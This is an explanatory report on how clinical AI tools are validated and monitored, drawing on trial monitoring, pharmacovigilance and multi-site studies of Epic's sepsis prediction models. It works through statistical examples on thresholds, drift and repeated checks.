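The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, but the new ones included PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the score to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys. Because the fault lay in how the model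 was connected to the hospital, more testing on the original images would not have revealed it.

Even the repaired model would have produced many false alarms. Of those 711 kidneys, 75 needed surgery. The model caught 97% of them and correctly cleared 54% of the rest, giving about 73 correct flags and 293 wrong ones. Only one flag in five was right, despite the score of 0.91. The team had chosen a threshold that would miss very few cases because missing a blockage was worse than raising a false alarm.

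Results for small groups are also uncertain. The model caught all six blocked kidneys among girls in the last dataset, but a model that catches only 80% on average would do the same about a quarter of the time.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians on site found to be true. No formal guidelines exist for running such trials. Even a well-run silent trial does not test how a tool affects the people who use it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that these trials can show whether a tool is accurate and reliable on incoming cases, but cannot directly show whether it saves pathologists time.

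Amsterdam could have run a silent trial between its test on old welfare applications and its live pilot. Caseworkers would have kept deciding as before, so the city could have compared their decisions with the model's and seen that the model flagged too many people before it caused any investigations. But checking a model's predictions is harder in welfare. The Toronto team could look up which infants had surgery, whatever the model had predicted. Amsterdam would have had to investigate some extra applicants, as it did in its earlier test.

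### Did good test scores mean better care?

To learn whether patients do better with an AI tool, researchers need to compare them with similar patients treated without it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI found in a search up to January 2026. The reviewers classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative.

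This record is encouraging, but the reviewers took the trial authors' interpretations into account, and trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published in journals. Whether a result counts as "positive" also depends on what the trial measured. The 17 trials of tools that interpret images and similar data consistently showed better diagnostic accuracy, which can contribute to better health but is not itself a health outcome. The 22 trials of conversational and adaptive tools had the most consistently good results, particularly in helping people manage chronic diseases and keep to their treatment.

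Results were mixed in the 15 trials of tools that predict a patient's risk or support a decision, and success depended on how well the tool fitted into the staff's work. A sepsis alarm with an excellent test score helps only if a nurse sees it in time, believes it and can do something she would not have done anyway. These tools need good test scores, but a good score is weak evidence that patients will benefit.

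A tool that scores worse than expected in live use may still benefit patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes tools that performed worse across several hospitals than on past data but were still associated with meaningful reductions in deaths among high-risk patients. Only eight of the 20 studies in that review tested a tool in live or prospective use.

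Trials also leave out some outcomes that patients care about. None of the trials in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* asked patients to report on their own health. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* cites a large study in which AI-assisted reading of mammograms found 17.6% more breast cancers without increasing the number of women called back, but notes that evidence on illness and death remains limited. Finding more cancers is valuable if earlier treatment improves women's health or survival, but less so if some of the extra tumours would never have harmed them.

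Randomised trials are expensive, and no hospital can run one for every AI tool. *AI as an intervention* suggests treating a tool like any other medical intervention, starting from the patient outcome it should improve and working backwards. Developers would use silent trials and past data to choose the version most likely to help, then run a randomised trial of that version.

### The committee that sees the results first

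A phase 3 trial can last for years. Somebody has to check the results while it runs, because one group of patients may be coming to harm. But researchers who see the results may start recruiting or treating patients differently, which biases the comparison. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a separate committee review the results, according to the US drug regulator's draft *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (FDA, 2001).

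The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a French and American trial in which pregnant women with HIV received either the drug AZT or a placebo. The researchers planned to study 636 mothers and their babies. After 363 births with known results, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. On the advice of the trial's data monitoring committee, the organisers stopped recruiting and offered AZT to all the women.

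Such a committee usually has three to nine members from outside the trial, including doctors and at least one statistician. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its guidance, recommends excluding anyone with a continuing financial tie to the company running the trial or to its direct competitors, other than the fee for serving on the committee. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. A written charter, ideally in place before the first patient joins, sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend.

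The committee is often the only group that can see results separately for each treatment while the trial is running. An independent statistician prepares these results. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. It may advise stopping because the treatment does not work, is causing unexpected harm or has clearly worked. It should not redesign the trial after seeing the results.

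A data monitoring committee's advice is not binding. EMA's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), from the European Union's medicines regulator, explains that only the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, can act on a recommendation to stop. A sponsor that disagrees should record its reasons and is strongly advised to tell the ethics committee and the regulator. If the sponsor and the committee still cannot agree, the committee may feel it must contact those bodies itself. According to the University of Washington's slides, sponsors almost always accept the advice.

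Like the University of Zurich's ethics committee, a data monitoring committee gives non-binding advice, but it routinely receives trial results and is backed by a regulator. An AI oversight body could use an independent statistician, as data monitoring committees do.

The rules on membership are harder to copy. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot wanted 12 more months of testing, and the benefit recipients on the Participation Council wanted the project to end. FDA's standard would probably have excluded them all as too committed to serve. Without them, the committee might interpret the figures more impartially, but it would also lose the people who know what a wrongful investigation is like. FDA's 2001 draft suggested a compromise, in which some committees would include someone who has the disease but is not in the trial.

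### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing, a single analysis at the end of the trial therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each additional analysis by the same standard raises the overall chance of one.

Testing a trial's accumulating data at the 5% level in five equally spaced looks gives a 14.2% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance would be 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each look used a separate set of patients, but it is lower in a trial because each look includes the earlier patients, so the results overlap. It rises to 19.3% with ten looks and 24.8% with twenty, and would reach 100% if the looks continued forever.

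Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a useless treatment in which 30% of patients in each group recovered on average. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was no longer significant. Anyone who had stopped the trial at the first significant result would have wrongly concluded that the treatment worked.

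Statisticians prevent this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. They measure the evidence with a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly the size of difference that chance typically produces. A single analysis at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. The University of Washington's slides give the z-score boundaries for five equally spaced looks under two well-known methods, shown here with the equivalent two-sided significance levels.

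| Look | Pocock z-score | Pocock level | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | O'Brien-Fleming level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.281 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.040 | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. It makes early stopping easier, but a trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 counts as a failure, although it would have succeeded without the earlier looks. Pocock later recommended against it. With five planned looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look i is 2.040 × √(5/i), so it requires very strong evidence early on, when results are unstable, and almost the ordinary standard at the end. The AZT trial had a z-score of 4.03 a little over halfway through, far above this boundary's 2.634 at the third look.

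These boundaries assume equally spaced looks at the data, but a later method, alpha spending, allows the timing to change. It sets how much of the 5% false-positive risk the trial may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke used this method and stopped after 174 of its 690 planned patients had completed follow-up.

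Committees usually demand less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Such caution adds little to the sample a trial needs. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, which studies early stopping in experiments that compare two versions of something, found that stopping rules called O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, with one interim look at the data, raised the largest sample needed by no more than 3.8%.

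### Checking a deployed model every month

False alarms are a bigger problem for a city that tests its benefits model every month. If each check uses only that month's cases, the checks share no data. Twelve checks at the 5% level then give a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year, even if neither the model nor the applicants have changed. If the city runs the same test on ten separate groups of applicants, a false alarm during the year is almost certain. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

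The city could pool all cases since launch, which makes false alarms rarer. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that testing growing data ten times, each at the 1.07% level, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But pooling suits a trial, where the treatment's effect is supposed to stay the same. A deployed model's performance can change, and pooling can hide a bad month behind two years of good results.

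Trial boundaries also divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among a fixed number of looks, but checks on a deployed model have no set end. The city could instead limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% per year by using a significance level of about 0.43% for each of the twelve monthly checks.

Suppose the model flags 500 people a month and 40% of the flags are normally right. A check at the 5% level sounds the alarm if that share falls below about 35.7%, and a stricter check at the 0.43% level does so if it falls below about 33.7%. If the true share drops to 34%, the looser check catches this in the first month about 79% of the time. The stricter check catches it in the first month about 45% of the time, and within three months about 83% of the time. With the stricter check, the city avoids most false alarms but takes about a month longer, on average, to detect the drop.

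That may be acceptable for a benefits tool but not for one that sets insulin doses. A deployer could use the looser level to decide when to look more closely and the stricter one for decisions that are hard to reverse.

All of this assumes that the true answers arrive promptly. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* notes that they may be late, too expensive to obtain or unethical to collect. A tool's correct predictions can also look wrong because doctors act on them. If a sepsis alarm prompts treatment that prevents sepsis, the alarm looks false.

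Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing real-time monitoring of clinical AI* describes a partial check on a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Five other models analyze the same scan, and the monitor measures how closely they agree with the tool. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the tool is right, because models that learned from similar scans may make the same mistakes.

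Keeping a comparison group would help more. A hospital could switch the alarm off in a few randomly chosen wards and compare their results with those of the other wards, as a trial does. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the alarm helps, but harder as evidence of a benefit builds up.

### What happens to a drug after approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that none of 3,000 people given it in a trial will be injured this way. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies after approval, a practice called *pharmacovigilance*.

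A report is only a suspicion, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Regulators rarely know exactly how many people took the drug, so they usually cannot calculate a rate. One solution is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem with the same share for all other drugs. Here are invented figures for a new drug.

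| | Liver injury | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio is (20 / 200) / (1,000 / 100,000), or 10% divided by 1%, which is 10. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

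A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. The ratio can also change when the risk of liver injury does not. If news coverage of a harmless rash prompted 800 extra reports about the new drug, liver injury would fall to 2% of the drug's reports and the ratio would fall to 2.

Most side effects never reach the database. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with other evidence of side effects, and found that a median of 94% went unreported. At that rate, the 20 reports of liver injury would represent more than 300 cases. Under-reporting can distort the ratio because doctors report some side effects, and some drugs, more than others. They are more likely to report a strange reaction to a new drug than a heart attack in an elderly patient, which seems to need no explanation.

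When a signal appears, regulators and companies examine the individual cases and look for better evidence, such as patients' health records. They may then change the drug's label, restrict who can take it or withdraw it. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors' reports are poor evidence that a drug causes such common conditions, so pharmacovigilance still needs trials.

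### Algorithmovigilance

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* reports that Peter Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* in 2021 for applying these ideas to algorithms in health care. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* defines it as organised methods for monitoring AI-driven health care for effectiveness and equity. The comparison with drugs holds to some extent even for models that nobody can explain. Doctors can responsibly prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown or turned out to differ from the original theory, partly because somebody keeps checking the results.

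The Crohn's disease article recommends writing a monitoring plan before a tool goes live. The plan would record the tool's starting performance, the data needed, the thresholds for an alert, who is responsible, and what would lead the hospital to restore an earlier version or retire the tool. It resembles a data monitoring committee's charter, and both make failures harder to explain away because people decide in advance what counts as failure.

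Practice has developed more slowly. The radiology team in *State of the AI* formed in 2019 to build algorithms and put them into use, but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* tracked a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risks. The model drifted relatively little between 2016 and 2019, and the researchers examined the pandemic years separately as a period of sudden change. They propose regular audits, after which a regulator could recertify a model, and immediate warnings to staff when its performance slips. A yearly audit can miss a sudden change for months, so the warnings may matter more.

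Reports of harm from AI devices go mainly to MAUDE, the FDA's database for problems with all kinds of medical devices. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described harm to someone, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. These figures don't measure how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many times staff used the devices or how many problems went unreported.

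*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a system designed for all medical devices captures the problems peculiar to AI. A cracked tube is easy to notice and report, but when a model misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and if anyone finds out later, the case looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. A model that has become slightly worse for older patients may make no single error that anyone would think to report.

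Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this gap in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found no matching report or notice for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. Manufacturers can discover faults through their own tests, and a search by name will miss some reports. Still, a regulator who had relied on these two sources alone would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices. Regulators also cannot calculate a reporting ratio for a device that has no reports.

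The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so the 43 recalls do not show that 43 products were dangerous. Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recall than most other faults. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with recorded problems of this kind. This fits the view that much of the risk lies outside the model, though the number of devices is small.

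Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. The gap narrows once other features are taken into account, which weakens this argument for requiring studies. For a typical device with no safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Whether the product included hardware made a larger difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

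### Where a drug differs from software

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so reports from Lisbon and Chicago concern the same thing. Software, however, changes over time, and according to *From model failure to system harm*, 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis had received software updates. Reports about an old version may not apply to the current one, and a fault introduced by an update starts with no reports. A useful report would therefore need to name the version, the hospital and the settings, including any threshold the hospital chose itself.

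The same version can also behave differently at different sites, as the Toronto model did when the image format changed. Patients also respond differently to drugs, but a hospital's computer system doesn't change the drug itself. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cases at 49 hospitals and 50% at a fiftieth of the same size. The overall miss rate is 10.8%, which would not raise concern. Combining reports from across a country works well for finding a drug's rare side effects, but for AI it can hide the worst failures. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, therefore consider the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap, and see silent trials as a way to help fill it.

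Software is easier to oversee than drugs in some ways. Drug regulators often have to estimate how many people a drug has affected, whereas an AI system can log every case it handles. A developer can also correct a fault everywhere within hours, while a drug company has to retrieve its tablets, but an update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

A drug that has passed phase 3 does not have to start testing again, but a sufficiently different version of a model is in effect a new product. Hospitals cannot feasibly run a randomised trial for each update when updates arrive every few weeks, but a silent trial takes little enough work to repeat. The hospital can keep using the old version, run the new one on the same patients without acting on its output, and examine the cases where the two disagree before deciding whether to switch.

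## How do hospitals check AI tools once they are in use?

A hospital comparing a new version of a model with the old one has to decide who will do the comparison and what result would prompt action. Sepsis alerts are a good case to study because hundreds of American hospitals use the same product and several have published tests of it. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

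### A model that spread before outsiders tested it

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (the ranking score used in the Toronto kidney test) of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its flags were correct.

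*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of this first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the studies came from Michigan, and the third covered nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards tells her little. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that Epic's own tests had used outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

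Epic's reported scores are sometimes accurate and sometimes too high. Patel and colleagues found that its deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care, scored 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. Its end-of-life index scored 0.76 in outside tests, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own. A hospital cannot tell from the vendor's documents which models' scores are too high.

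Any hospital using the sepsis model had the records needed to test it, but no one was clearly responsible for doing so. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines the model as a case of an "accountability vacuum", in which laws exist but organisations do not clearly assign or carry out the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a tool.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022 and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, starting when each one switched it on. They followed 227,091 adult visits, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the old version kept running in the background for comparison.

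The score needed to catch a given share of cases differed between sites, so the researchers found the threshold at which each site's model caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
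| Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flags that are right (positive predictive value) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its flags were right. Among the cases the new version caught, the median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site.

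The results were weakest at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large referral hospitals with more complex patients. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis that begins at home.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70). Staff may have recognised many of these patients without help, since they were already very ill, but a hospital that expects the alert to catch 60% of its sepsis cases would find that it catches fewer.

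Wong and colleagues did not measure whether more patients survived. In an earlier randomised trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when their doctors and a pharmacist could see a sepsis warning.

The study also included a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common among older, male, white and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance in each group closely followed the group's sepsis rate. The researchers found no major sign that any of these characteristics in itself made the model work better or worse.

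That finding is reassuring about bias, but one threshold can still produce very different results for different groups of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston, without fine-tuning. At a threshold of 25, it caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the 35% figure is uncertain. Still, a hospital committee would have to decide whether to accept these differences or set separate thresholds by age.

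### Why hospitals cannot share one setting

Putting the table's figures into the formula for positive predictive value shows how much the local setting matters. For Michigan the formula gives

(0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%,

and for Oregon

(0.064 × 0.60) / (0.064 × 0.60 + 0.936 × 0.12) = 0.0384 / 0.1507 = 25%.

Out of 1,000 patients, Michigan's staff would see 188 flagged, 25 of whom would have sepsis. Oregon's staff would see 151 flagged, and 38 of them, about 25%, would have sepsis. The published figure for Oregon is 26%, and the difference comes from rounding.

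Oregon did better partly because its model wrongly flagged fewer people and partly because sepsis was more common there. With Michigan's sepsis rate, the share of Oregon's flags that were correct would drop from 25% to about 18%. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At Michigan, the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer at 25. At the other three sites, it would have caught more than 60% at 25, but with more false alarms. Each site had also fine-tuned its own copy of the model, so a score of 25 meant different things at different sites. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get a different balance of missed cases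 and false alarms.

*Local validation*, testing a system on the population and in the setting where it will be used, lets a hospital make an informed choice of threshold. The 60% figure was only a common research benchmark. A hospital might prefer to catch 80% of cases and employ more staff to review the flags.

### What the alerts cost the staff

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 visits a day. At the 60% setting, the model would flag about 51 patients a day at Michigan, seven of them correctly, and 13 or 14 a day at MetroHealth, three of them correctly. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each flagged patient, that is more than eight hours of work a day at Michigan and a little over two at MetroHealth.

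The burden is heavier if staff have to answer every alert, because one patient can trigger many. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. For the whole hospital stay, the figure was four to eight. The alert therefore works better for putting patients on a watchlist than for prompting immediate treatment.

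Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours, which cuts their number but can hide the important ones. Tuttle and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they used every score as it arrived, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can mute the alert when it would be most useful.

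In the four-site study, the AUROC for individual scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, and the gap between the two methods was smaller, perhaps because those sites had fine-tuned the model. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should still test the model with muting on, since its staff will use it that way.

### Detecting drift

A tool that passes its local test can get worse later, even if nobody changes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists causes such as changes in patients, medical practice, devices, coding systems and the software that supplies the data. For example, if a hospital's laboratory began returning blood counts more slowly, more patients would go without a reliable sepsis score in their first hour.

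To detect this, a hospital first needs a baseline. It can record the results of its local validation, overall and for each group of patients, along with the normal range of the figures it can check daily. It also needs to keep records of individual cases. *PACS-AI*, an open platform for running imaging models in hospitals, logs the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every case, as described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). Staff need the version number to tell later whether a fault began with an update.

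The hospital then has to wait for outcomes. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if staff took a body fluid sample, gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and recorded a marked worsening of organ function around the same time. Establishing this takes a day or more. For a tool that predicts readmission within 30 days, the wait is at least a month. Meanwhile, the hospital can track signs that appear sooner but are less informative.

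| What the hospital watches | When it is known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with no blood count in the first hour | Same day | Faults in any other input |
| Share of patients flagged | Same day | Whether the flags are right |
| Share of alerts that staff dismiss | Same day | Cases where staff are wrong |
| Share of cases caught, and of flags that are right | Days to weeks | Distortions caused by treatment |
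| Time to antibiotics, and deaths | Weeks | Whether the alert or something else caused a change |

Next, the hospital sets thresholds for acting, and these depend on how many cases it sees. Michigan had about 336 sepsis cases a month in the study. If the model normally catches 60%, chance alone will usually move a month's result by up to five points either way, so a fall to 50% would stand out within a month. A hospital with five cases a month has 60 in a year, so chance can move even its yearly result by about 12 points, and it could miss the same fall for a year or more. The thresholds must also allow for false alarms from repeated checks, as the stopping rules in clinical trials do.

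*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests other triggers that a hospital could write down in advance, including more false positives, important missed cases, harmful follow-up treatment and unacceptable gaps between groups of patients. Such gaps can develop after launch. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *fairness drift* for performance that changes unequally between groups over time. This is hard to detect in small groups, for the same reason that small hospitals struggle to detect any drift.

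Somebody must then be responsible for reading the figures. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight body that includes clinicians, data scientists, and experts in safety, privacy and law. For a sepsis alert, the owner might be the head of the emergency department. The owner might notice that nurses have started dismissing alerts, and the oversight body could order a change affecting several departments.

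A hospital should find the cause of a problem before choosing a response. In the Toronto kidney case, the cause was an image format, so converting the files made more sense than retraining the model on the faulty input. If the input data are sound, the hospital can adjust the model's threshold, fine-tune it again, limit it to wards where it works, return to an earlier version or switch it off.

An AI tool can be hard to switch off once a hospital relies on it. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not stop them. A hospital with no other way to screen for sepsis will hesitate to withdraw a failing alert. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* therefore recommends that hospitals prepare a rollback plan before they launch a high-risk tool. The plan needs to specify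 the old procedure and who still knows how to do it.

### When an alert changes the outcome it predicts

A working alert changes doctors' decisions, which then affect the data the hospital uses to judge the alert. Among 1,000 patients at Michigan's rates, about 41 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 25 of them along with 163 other patients.

Suppose staff respond to ten of the 25 so quickly that the patients' organs never deteriorate. The records now show 31 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 15. Because the alert helped those ten patients, the model's catch rate appears to have fallen from 60% to 48%, and the share of its flags that were correct from 13% to 8%. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would learn that the warning signs in those ten patients were harmless.

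The records can also make the alert look better than it is. Among the 163 people wrongly flagged, some have failing organs for another reason, such as heart disease. If the alert prompts a doctor to order samples and antibiotics for ten of them, just in case, those ten patients can meet the definition of sepsis. The records then show 51 cases, 35 of them flagged, a catch rate of 69%.

Wong and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version went live, and found no significant change. They note that the old version had already been sending alerts, so the switch probably altered doctors' behaviour less than a new alert would have. The comparison is useful but cannot rule the problem out, because if both effects above happened at once, with ten cases prevented and ten added, the records would still show 41 cases.

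Their definition also leaves out anyone who had sepsis but never had samples taken and antibiotics given. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient, no missed case appears in the records.

A hospital can reduce these distortions by having doctors who don't know the model's scores review a sample of charts, including some from patients the model did not flag. It can also judge the alert only on scores from before anyone acted. Wong and colleagues did something similar, using the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body fluid sample as the cutoff. The AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the second version did more than repeat what doctors already suspected. Switching the alert off in a few randomly chosen wards would give the clearest answer, if the hospital can justify it.

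### Controlling changes to the model

Any repair to a model also creates a new risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat each update as a formal change, with a version number, a test chosen in advance, a recorded approval and a way to return to the previous version.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar tool for manufacturers, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis device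 might allow retraining every six months on new patients if the new version catches at least as many cases in every age group. The plan could not turn a device for adults into one for children, because that would change the device's intended use.

This removes a reason to leave a known fault unfixed. But the plan covers what the manufacturer does, so a hospital still has to test whether an approved update works on its own patients and at its own threshold.

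Karolinska Institutet in Sweden has developed a more detailed procedure called AEGIS, which researchers published in October 2026. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, fixed rules sort each new version into one of four groups: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review or reject. A separate alarm can go off when the version in use shows signs of trouble. Having a separate alarm is sensible because the current version may need attention when no update is available.

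Strict control can also delay improvements. Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, three years after its replacement came out. Those organisations may have had good reasons to wait, such as the work of fine-tuning and testing. But the new version was better at all four sites in the study, so a review process should consider the harm of keeping an old model as well as the risk of adopting a new one.

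The FDA's plans also apply only to software it regulates as a medical device, and Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, if doctors can check the basis for its advice. In 2022 the FDA said that software that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm for sepsis counts as a device. In January 2026 it loosened its guidance on decision support and no longer intends to enforce device rules against some tools that give doctors a single recommendation, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals.

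The FDA has asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

FDA clearance does not replace local checks either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Some devices, such as those that only speed up a measurement, may not need an outcome trial. But a hospital cannot assume from clearance alone that a tool will help its patients.

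### What hospitals say they do

The best figures on how hospitals check AI come from a partly government-funded survey of American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Those hospitals also answered questions about how they checked it.

| In 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
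|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
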